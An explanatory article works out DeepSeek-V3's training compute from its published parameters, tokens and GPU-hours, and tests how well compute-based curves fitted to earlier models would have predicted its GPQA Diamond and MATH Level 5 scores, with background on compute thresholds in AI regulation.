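# Predicting DeepSeek-V3's benchmark scores from its training compute: a retrospective test

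## The question and the background it needs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The link is close enough that governments and researchers use compute to guess how capable a model is before testing it.

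DeepSeek-V3 is a good case for checking that guess. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this large language model in December 2024, after training it with roughly 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The question is what scores someone should have predicted from only that figure and the compute and scores of earlier models, and how wrong they would have been. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the prediction would have been roughly twenty percentage points too low. The error could come from a bad count of the compute, a badly chosen curve or ordinary scatter between models. It could also mean that DeepSeek got more out of each operation than other developers did.

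### Why outsiders look at compute

Compute has practical advantages for anyone judging a developer from outside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it by far the most common metric for thresholds in AI policy. Developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. The report warns against using it alone, partly because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve.

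Several laws already depend on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts by default as having "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties on testing, incident reporting and security. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the California and New York thresholds at 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3 took well under half the European figure, so the default does not apply to it. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the threshold should change over time. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, so a model below the threshold is not necessarily exempt.

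People still disagree about where to set the compute threshold. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he said was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If both figures are right, the training compute of some leading models differs by more than a factor of ten.

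*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that training compute tracks a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) quite smoothly, but tracks performance on real tasks much less predictably. The article therefore recommends thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A filter can tolerate some misses, but using one developer's declared compute to measure that developer's model leaves less room for error, because a trend that holds on average can still be far off for a single model.

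The size of the prediction error also matters for revising thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. To apply that rule, a regulator has to know how much performance to expect from a given amount of compute and how much variation around that expectation is normal.

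### Compute, tokens and parameters

FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The law journal article compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model processes each token by multiplying and adding with them. Training compute therefore grows with the number of parameters used for each token and the number of tokens in the training text.

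Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant using example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. Published compute estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's definition of training compute also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

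The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. These figures leave out earlier research and experiments. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the total, but benchmark scores usually come from the model after this stage, so post-training can affect a score more than its share of the compute suggests.

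### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

In a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters, every token passes through a shared part of 20 million. The other 80 million form eight experts of 10 million each, and a small component called a router picks two experts for each token. For the token "enzyme", the router scores all eight experts, and only the two with the highest scores, experts 3 and 7, process it. For the next token, "binds", it might pick experts 1 and 3. Each token uses 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 million parameters. The model therefore has 100 million total parameters and 40 million active ones, and a dense model of the same total size would need 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token.

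DeepSeek-V3 does this on a far larger scale. In 58 of its 61 layers, the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, about one in eighteen, are active for each token. An outsider's compute figure therefore depends heavily on whether they count active or total parameters.

DeepSeek released the model's weights for download on 25 December 2024 and its technical report a day later. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and a cluster of 2,048 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the official training run cost $5.576 million. *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (Willison, 2024) compares this run with that of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta that took about eleven times as many GPU-hours on a similar amount of text. The post also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that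 a model this capable was supposed to need a cluster of closer to 16,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI, a research group, ranks models on an index that combines benchmark results. According to its *DeepSeek-V3* page, the model ranked 5th of 87 tracked models at release and now ranks 160th of 248, level with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters according to its name. The relation between size and score has therefore changed a good deal in two years, so a test of how compute predicted scores in December 2024 has to use models from that time.

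### The two benchmarks

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. In one sample question, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. The uncertainty principle gives the shorter-lived state an energy spread of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that.

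Experts at PhD level in the relevant field score 65% on the wider GPQA set, and the expert baseline for the Diamond subset is 69.7%, according to the *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, an open library of test code.

MATH Level 5 consists of the 1,324 test problems rated hardest in MATH, a dataset of American competition problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which has 12,500 problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Answers are free-form, so guesses are rarely right. On a sample of 20 problems from all levels, a university student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

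Epoch AI runs both tests itself on the chat version of each model, typically 16 times for GPQA Diamond and 8 for MATH Level 5. It uses the same prompt for every model, which makes the scores easier to compare because they depend on the test settings. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%. A few weak models score below 25% because they don't format their answers as required. Epoch AI also cautions that developers may have trained on problems that overlap with MATH Level 5.

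The top scores are now 97% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on MATH Level 5, so neither benchmark separates today's best models. In late 2024, the top scores on both were still well below 100%.

### Fitting a curve and measuring a miss

These models' training compute ranges from below 10²⁴ to above 10²⁵ FLOP. On a linear axis, the smaller models would be crowded together at one end, so analysts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. A straight line on such a plot means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score.

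Here are five invented models, with the line that fits them best:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Measured score | Score on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²³ | 27% | 24% | +3 |
| B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 25% | 30% | −5 |
| C | 10²⁴ | 39% | 36% | +3 |
| D | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 42% | −3 |
| E | 10²⁵ | 50% | 48% | +2 |

For a model with compute C, the line is

score = 36 + 12 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴).

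The fitted line passes through 36% at 10²⁴ FLOP and rises 12 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, or about 3.6 points with each doubling. A residual is the measured score minus the line's value at the same compute. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which here is 9 + 25 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 56.

Now a sixth model, F, arrives with 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The line predicts 42%, and F scores 52%. Is a residual of +10 large? That depends on how far models usually fall from the line. To find the typical scatter s, divide 56 by 3 and take the square root, which gives 4.3 points. (The divisor is 3 because five points went into the fit and the line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope.) A prediction for a new model carries some extra uncertainty, because the line itself rests on only a few points. The standard formula for the prediction error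 is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where n is the number of models in the fit, x is the logarithm of the new model's compute, the xᵢ are the logarithms for the models in the fit, and x̄ is their average. For F this gives 4.3 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 4.9 points. The last term grows as the new model moves away from the middle of the data.

So F beat its prediction by about two prediction errors. Dividing the residual, which is the size of the miss in points, by the prediction error shows how surprising the miss is. With only five models in the fit, two prediction errors is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a miss of ten points or more in either direction would occur about one time in seven.

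The slope of 12 agrees with Epoch AI's finding that GPQA Diamond scores rise by around 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that level, most models barely beat guessing, so a single straight line cannot fit the whole range.

A fitted trend can also fail badly when extended beyond its data. In 2021 the best language models scored under 7% on the full MATH set, and larger models did hardly better than small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues extended that trend on a logarithmic scale and estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Less than four years later, DeepSeek-V3's base model scored 61.6% with 671 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had given their estimate as a reason to think that bigger models alone would not be enough, and they may well have been right about that. DeepSeek-V3's scores are easier to predict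 from compute than a 40% score was in 2021, because earlier models in Epoch AI's data used both less and more training compute, from under 10²⁴ FLOP to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B.

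## Counting DeepSeek-V3's training compute

A forecaster needs only DeepSeek-V3's training compute to predict its scores from a fitted curve. DeepSeek's technical report doesn't give a total in FLOP, but it lists the model's size, the number of training tokens and the GPU-hours. A later DeepSeek paper added the FLOP per token. The total can be calculated from these figures in several ways, with results from about 3.3 to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

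### Six operations per parameter per token

For most language models, researchers use a simple rule:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six comes from counting the arithmetic for one token, as Epoch AI explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Most parameters are weights in large matrices. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the model multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. The backward pass computes how to change the weights to reduce the error. It goes through the layers in reverse, computing how the error depends on each layer's weights and on its inputs. Each of these two computations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per weight, which brings the total to six.

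A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights. The forward pass takes six multiplications and six additions, or 12 operations. The backward pass takes 12 operations to compute the gradients for the weights and 12 for the inputs. The total is 36 operations, or six per weight.

Updating the weights also takes arithmetic, but it happens only once per batch. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff about the hardware, reports 19.9 seconds per step and 272.8 billion tokens a day. Each batch therefore had about 63 million tokens, so the update adds negligible arithmetic per token.

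For an MoE model, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, applies the rule only to the experts that a token uses. The experts that the router chooses from hold 58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 weights, or about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, by the arithmetic in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. The other 17 billion process every token. Each token also goes to 8 of the 256 experts, which adds 654 / 32, or about 20 billion, for a total of 37 billion active parameters.

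The active count for DeepSeek-V3 is then

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 222 billion FLOP per token. Epoch AI's article on R1 has the same calculation, rounded to 3 × 10²⁴. Some authors treat a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation, which would halve the figure. Epoch AI counts them as two, because chip makers usually do so when they state a chip's speed.

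### Checking the count against the chips

Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the active count by the GPU-seconds gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Zhao and colleagues describe as similar to the H100 but with slower links between chips, to comply with regulations.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. The H800's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and about twice that in FP8, an 8-bit format. DeepSeek-V3's 343 trillion FLOP per second is therefore 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8 and some in BF16, so a fair measure of utilisation lies between the two. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%, so 35% looks ordinary and 17% looks low.

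Epoch AI's estimate, in its article on R1, was 23% of the FP8 peak. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the slower version of the H800, which plugs into a standard server slot. Zhao and colleagues later confirmed that DeepSeek used the SXM version, so the figure here is lower.

Utilisation is low in a model like this partly because each token's eight experts usually sit on different GPUs, which have to send one another a lot of data. Epoch AI estimated that just the first step, sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass, moved about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run. On the slower network between servers, that step alone would take more than 11 days, and the other steps would multiply that time several times, while the real run took about 54 days. DeepSeek limited the problem by sending each token to experts on at most four servers and by overlapping communication with arithmetic. Even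 so, Zhao and colleagues report that about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step were idle time, and that communication took up as many as 20 of each chip's processing units.

With all 671 billion parameters in the rule, each GPU would have needed to run at about 6,200 trillion FLOP per second, three times its FP8 peak. DeepSeek-V3's training therefore cannot have involved that many operations in the published hours, though the total count may still be useful as a measure of the model's capacity.

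The published GPU-hours are a weak check on the token count. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total of 2,664,000. That total therefore seems to have been calculated from a measured speed and the token count, not recorded separately on the cluster. The speed in Zhao and colleagues' paper gives nearly the same total, 2.667 million hours, but DeepSeek measured that speed too. Outsiders can count the parameters because the weights are public, but they have to trust DeepSeek for the tokens and the hours.

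An estimate from GPU-hours alone is less reliable because it requires a guess at utilisation. A comment in *artemium's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, multiplied 2.8 million GPU-hours by an FP8 peak of 1,400 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%. The result was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times the active count. Nearly all of the excess comes from the assumed 40%, which is ordinary for large runs but was too high for this one in FP8.

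### Operations that the rule misses

The largest omission is in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the tokens before it. The rule includes the weights that prepare tokens for this comparison but leaves out the comparisons themselves, which multiply together numbers computed from the text and use no parameters. The compute they require grows with the length of the text.

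Zhao and colleagues include these operations and give a figure of 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13% above the active count.

They also report the speed of each GPU in two ways. Counting only comparisons with earlier tokens, it was 385 trillion FLOP per second. Some software also compares each token with later ones, then discards the results because a model must not see the text it is trying to predict. Including these discarded operations, the speed was 432 trillion FLOP per second, which implies about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole run, the highest of the serious estimates.

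These two speeds differ by 47 trillion FLOP per second, or about 30 billion FLOP per token, which is the compute needed to compare each token with later ones. Comparing it with earlier ones takes the same amount. Subtracting that amount from the 250 billion leaves 220 billion, almost exactly the 222 billion from the rule, so DeepSeek's count and the rule agree on everything except attention.

The agreement also suggests that DeepSeek's 250 billion leaves out multi-token prediction. During pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned to predict the token after next as well as the next one, using an extra layer that is not part of the 671 billion parameters. This layer and the second use of the table that turns the model's output into tokens involve about 1.6 billion active parameters, which adds roughly 4%, or 0.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

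Context extension, the later stage that prepared the model for longer texts, adds 0.16 × 10²⁴ if its 119,000 GPU-hours ran at 385 trillion FLOP per second. Post-training adds less than 0.01 × 10²⁴ on the same assumption. These bring the total to about 4.0 × 10²⁴.

For comparing DeepSeek-V3 with other models, though, 3.3 × 10²⁴ is the better figure, because Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, and for language models it usually does so with the same rule. The rule's accuracy varies by model. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 2,430 billion FLOP per token, within 1% of the 2,448 billion that Zhao and colleagues list. It falls further short for DeepSeek-V3 because the model does a lot of attention arithmetic for its number of active parameters. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek-V3 generates text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model after about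 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. For Qwen-72B, however, the rule gives 432 billion FLOP per token, more than the 394 billion that Zhao and colleagues list, and they don't explain the difference.

FLOP figures also don't account for numerical precision. Epoch AI counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one, although the chip can do twice as many FP8 operations per second. This would be a problem if the model learned much less per FP8 operation, but in DeepSeek's tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, FP8 lowered accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to BF16.

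### What the $5.576 million covers

At the assumed rent of $2 an hour, pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of DeepSeek's published cost, context extension for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. The total is an estimate of what the final run would have cost on rented chips. It leaves out the earlier experiments, staff, overheads and the price of buying a cluster.

Many people doubted the figure when DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and argued that the run was, if anything, expensive for the amount of arithmetic involved, because utilisation was so low. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, estimates in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, shared about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H800's generation. That is compatible with a final run on 2,048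 of them, because a company can own far more chips than it uses for one run, and most of the computing behind a model usually happens outside the final run.

According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. So for each dollar these companies spent on final runs, they spent between about $3.40 and $9.40 on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If DeepSeek's spending was similar, the compute used to develop V3 cost tens of millions of dollars in total. The ratio of other compute to final-run compute would probably be lower in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

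The active count excludes all this work, including any failed runs. It also excludes the compute behind other models whose outputs DeepSeek trained on. For example, DeepSeek used reasoning examples generated by one of its internal models during post-training. Such distillation could raise scores without adding much to the count.

These exclusions matter less for a comparison than for a cost estimate. The compute figures for other models usually have the same gaps, so a curve fitted to them already reflects the benefit of a typical amount of excluded work. The exclusions would distort DeepSeek-V3's prediction only if DeepSeek benefited unusually much or unusually little from that work. There is some reason to suspect that it did, because a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work and skip some experiments. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the three companies it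 studied. MiniMax's higher share fits the pattern and Z.ai's does not, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

The count also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, because the V3 released in December 2024 had not gone through it. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of this training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two. That compute helps explain R1's scores.

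### How much an error in the compute matters

Because the curve uses the logarithm of compute, moderate errors have little effect. With a slope of 12 points for each tenfold increase, which is Epoch AI's finding for GPQA Diamond, a true compute 20% higher than the figure used would make the predicted score too low by

12 × log₁₀(1.2) ≈ 0.95 points.

A benchmark with a curve twice as steep would double that. The table applies the same calculation to the counts above.

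| Way of counting | Training compute (FLOP) | Change in predicted GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| Active count | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| DeepSeek's FLOP per token | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | +0.6 |
| Same, plus multi-token prediction and context extension | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | +1.0 |
| Same as the second row, with the discarded attention operations | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | +1.2 |
| GPU-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | +2.8 |
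| Pretraining GPU-hours at the full FP8 peak | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | +9.1 |

The last row is an upper limit that assumes every H800 ran at its maximum FP8 speed for every pretraining hour, which no large training run achieves. Even then, the prediction would rise by only nine points, whereas DeepSeek-V3 scored roughly twenty points above its prediction on GPQA Diamond.

To close a gap of twenty points, the true compute would have to be about 46 times the active count, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since the public weights fix the number of active parameters, DeepSeek would have had to train on almost 700 trillion tokens and report 14.8 trillion. At the reported run's speed per GPU, that would have taken 50,000 GPUs more than three months. Such a run is physically possible, but Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens in line with other models of this size.

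## Choosing the reference models and the form of the curve

Predicting a score from DeepSeek-V3's active count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP requires a curve relating compute to benchmark scores. The curve depends on which earlier models go into the fit and what shape the analyst allows. Because the analyst already knows roughly how well DeepSeek-V3 scored, either choice could steer the prediction towards the actual score or away from it.

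### Rules for a fair test

The reference models should all predate DeepSeek-V3, because a forecaster in December 2024 would have had only those. The prediction therefore needs a new fit to older models instead of Epoch AI's published slopes, which are 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. The text accompanying those slopes discusses DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, so they probably reflect R1 and perhaps DeepSeek-V3 itself. They are still good enough for estimating how much a small error in compute would change the predicted scores.

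One organisation should also have tested every model in the same way. Anthropic's GPQA Diamond score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ten points higher than Epoch AI's, which is about half of the gap that needs explaining for DeepSeek-V3. The compute figures need a common method too, so DeepSeek-V3's figure is based on its active parameter count.

The hardest rule to keep is not choosing reference models after seeing DeepSeek-V3's scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and testing them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. That is no longer possible for DeepSeek-V3. The next best option is to exclude a model only for a fault in its data, never for its distance from the curve, and to report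 the result with and without the exclusions.

### The reference dataset

Epoch AI's table lists 48 models with a GPQA Diamond score and 42 with a MATH Level 5 score, all released before November 2024. It has compute estimates for 20 of the 48 and 12 of the 42. Ten models have both scores and a compute estimate.

| Model | Released | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
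| Gemma 2 9B | Jun 2024 | 0.43 | 32% | 18% |
| Yi-34B | Nov 2023 | 0.61 | 16% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 0.72 | 30% | 8% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | May 2024 | 0.73 | 6% | – |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Jan 2024 | 0.80 | 21% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 0.81 | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 | 42% | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Jun 2024 | 1.3 | 43% | – |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Feb 2024 | 1.3 | 29% | 19% |
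| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Sep 2024 | 1.8 | – | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Jun 2024 | 2.1 | 35% | 23% |
| DBRX | Mar 2024 | 2.6 | 30% | – |
| Qwen2 72B | Jun 2024 | 3.0 | 38% | 43% |
| Hermes 2 Theta 70B | Jun 2024 | 6.3 | 37% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sep 2024 | 7.8 | – | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 7.9 | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Jul 2024 | 7.9 | 45% | 39% |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 11 | 34% | 21% |
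| GLM-4 | Jun 2024 | 12 | 36% | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 18 | 42% | – |
| GPT-4 | Jun 2023 | 21 | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 38 | 51% | 45% |

DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is close to the geometric mean for the reference models on both benchmarks, which is 2.9 × 10²⁴ for the 20 GPQA Diamond models and 4.1 × 10²⁴ for the 12 MATH Level 5 models. An error in the curve's slope therefore has little effect on the prediction, while an error in its height has a much larger one.

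The table also shows that scores follow compute only loosely. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, released three months apart by the same company, have the same compute figure, but the newer model scores 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 higher on MATH Level 5. Qwen2.5 72B, with almost the same compute, scores 58% on MATH Level 5, 36 points above Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI describes the MATH Level 5 trend as much noisier than the one for GPQA Diamond, and with 12 models instead of 20, there is also less data to average out the noise.

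### Weak points in the data

Three of the compute figures are close to guesses. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Epoch AI multiplied the reported ten trillion training tokens by someone else's speculative figure of 200 billion parameters, and puts the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way. That range is wider than the whole reference set, which spans a factor of about 90. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI based its figure for Mistral Large on a report that the French company Mistral AI had spent less than €20 million on training. It assumed that all €20 million went on renting chips at €1.90 an hour and that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

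The three models with guessed compute pull down the right-hand end of the curve. Only five of the 20 GPQA Diamond models lie above 10²⁵ FLOP, and these are three of them. They score 33% to 36%, while the other two, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B, score 42% and 51%.

Even a well-documented model can have two plausible compute estimates. Meta's published numbers for Llama 3 70B give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from GPU-hours at an assumed utilisation of 43%. Epoch AI took the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴. Hermes 2 Theta, which Nous Research built on Llama 3 70B, is listed at the lower estimate, so the same pretraining run appears in the table at two levels of compute. The difference changes the predicted score by only about one point.

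The curve leaves out the best models of late 2024 because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them. The five highest GPQA Diamond scores in its table belong to OpenAI's o1-preview (70%) and o1-mini (61%), two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58% and 56%) and the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (58%). The two o1 models reason at length before answering, so they would be poor comparisons for DeepSeek-V3 anyway, but the other three would have been useful. The curve therefore covers only developers that disclosed enough for an estimate, and in 2024 the leading companies disclosed little. It is hard to say which way this biases the prediction, since the missing models may have used a great deal of compute.

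The table also has no GPQA Diamond score for Qwen2.5 72B, which came out three months before DeepSeek-V3, so the newest GPQA Diamond reference models with known compute are from July 2024.

Some of the lowest scores don't measure knowledge. Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 6%. Random guessing would score between about 19% and 31% in about 95% of runs, so a score this low almost certainly comes from answers in the wrong format. The same fault probably explains Yi-34B's 16%. DeepSeek LLM 67B's 21% could be due to bad luck, formatting or both.

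DeepSeek-V2's score raises a different doubt, because it may belong to a later model. Epoch AI got 42% by testing "deepseek-chat" through DeepSeek's own online service, whereas DeepSeek's report on V3 gives V2 35.3%. In Epoch AI's MATH Level 5 results, "deepseek-chat" is the name for DeepSeek-V2.5, the September 2024 model that merged V2's chat and coding versions. DeepSeek evidently changed the model behind the name, and Epoch AI may have run the GPQA Diamond test after the change. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which Epoch AI tested as "deepseek-coder", scored only one point higher, as it would if both names already led to the merged model. In that case both scores are matched with too little compute, because Epoch AI's figure for V2.5 is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

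Random variation between runs is a smaller problem. Epoch AI lists standard deviations of about 0.5 to 4.3 points for the 20 GPQA Diamond scores. For the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the table has 58%, while Epoch AI reports 55% elsewhere. Test settings also varied a little. The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, ranged from 0.2 for Nemotron-4 to 1.0 for the DeepSeek-V2 models.

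Dropping the three models whose compute was guessed raises the predicted GPQA Diamond score by a point or two, and so does dropping the three that scored below chance. But using DeepSeek's own figure of 35.3% for V2 lowers it slightly. An analyst who wanted to shrink DeepSeek-V3's lead could therefore do so with exclusions that sound reasonable, though these would not remove it.

### A straight line or an S-curve

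The simplest curve is the kind of straight line fitted earlier to the five invented models, with height a and slope b:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C),

where C is training compute. Anyone can check the fit with a spreadsheet, but the line has no limits. Far enough to the right it predicts scores above 100%, and far enough to the left it predicts scores below what a guesser would get.

An S-curve solves both problems. One version that allows for guessing is

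score = g + (1 − g) × 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀(C))),

where g is the score from guessing, 25% for GPQA Diamond and practically zero for MATH Level 5. The fraction at the end runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the share of questions the model can really answer. A model that can answer 66 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and guesses on the other 132 should get 66 + 33 = 99 right, or 50%. So a score of 50% means real ability on only a third of the questions.

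By this estimate, every reference model is on the lower part of the S. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51%, could answer only about 35% of the questions without guessing. The data therefore can't show where the curve flattens at the top. The S-curve can't go as low as 6%, so the models that failed on answer format fall far below it however it is fitted. In the middle of the data, around DeepSeek-V3's compute, the two shapes should give nearly the same score.

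### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Training loss follows compute smoothly. Accuracy depends on the same underlying probabilities, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that converting those probabilities to accuracy removes much of the regularity.

Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct option of a four-option question. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2, so the model picks the correct option and its accuracy is 1. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it picks that option and its accuracy is 0. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the model divides probability among the wrong options.

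Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by correlating the models' results on each question with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the raw log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to compare the correct answer with the listed alternatives, and it fell further when they used accuracy. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because probability moving from one wrong option to another can flip an answer without any opposite shift to cancel it.

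In Epoch AI's test, by contrast, models write out their reasoning before they choose an option. They can still choose a plausible wrong one, so some of this irregularity probably carries over to GPQA Diamond.

### Fitting accuracy directly

Newer work is more optimistic about predicting accuracy, at least under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study by researchers at Apple, fitted accuracy Q to compute with the formula

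−log(Q) = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase in compute would halve the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model at 25% would rise to 50%, and another tenfold increase would take it to 71%. The gains are large at first and shrink as the score approaches 100%, much as in the upper half of an S-curve.

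Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the formula was off by 1.5 points on average, while methods that first predicted the loss and then converted it to accuracy were off by more than 4. These methods often fitted the existing data well, but errors in the predicted loss grew when it was converted to accuracy.

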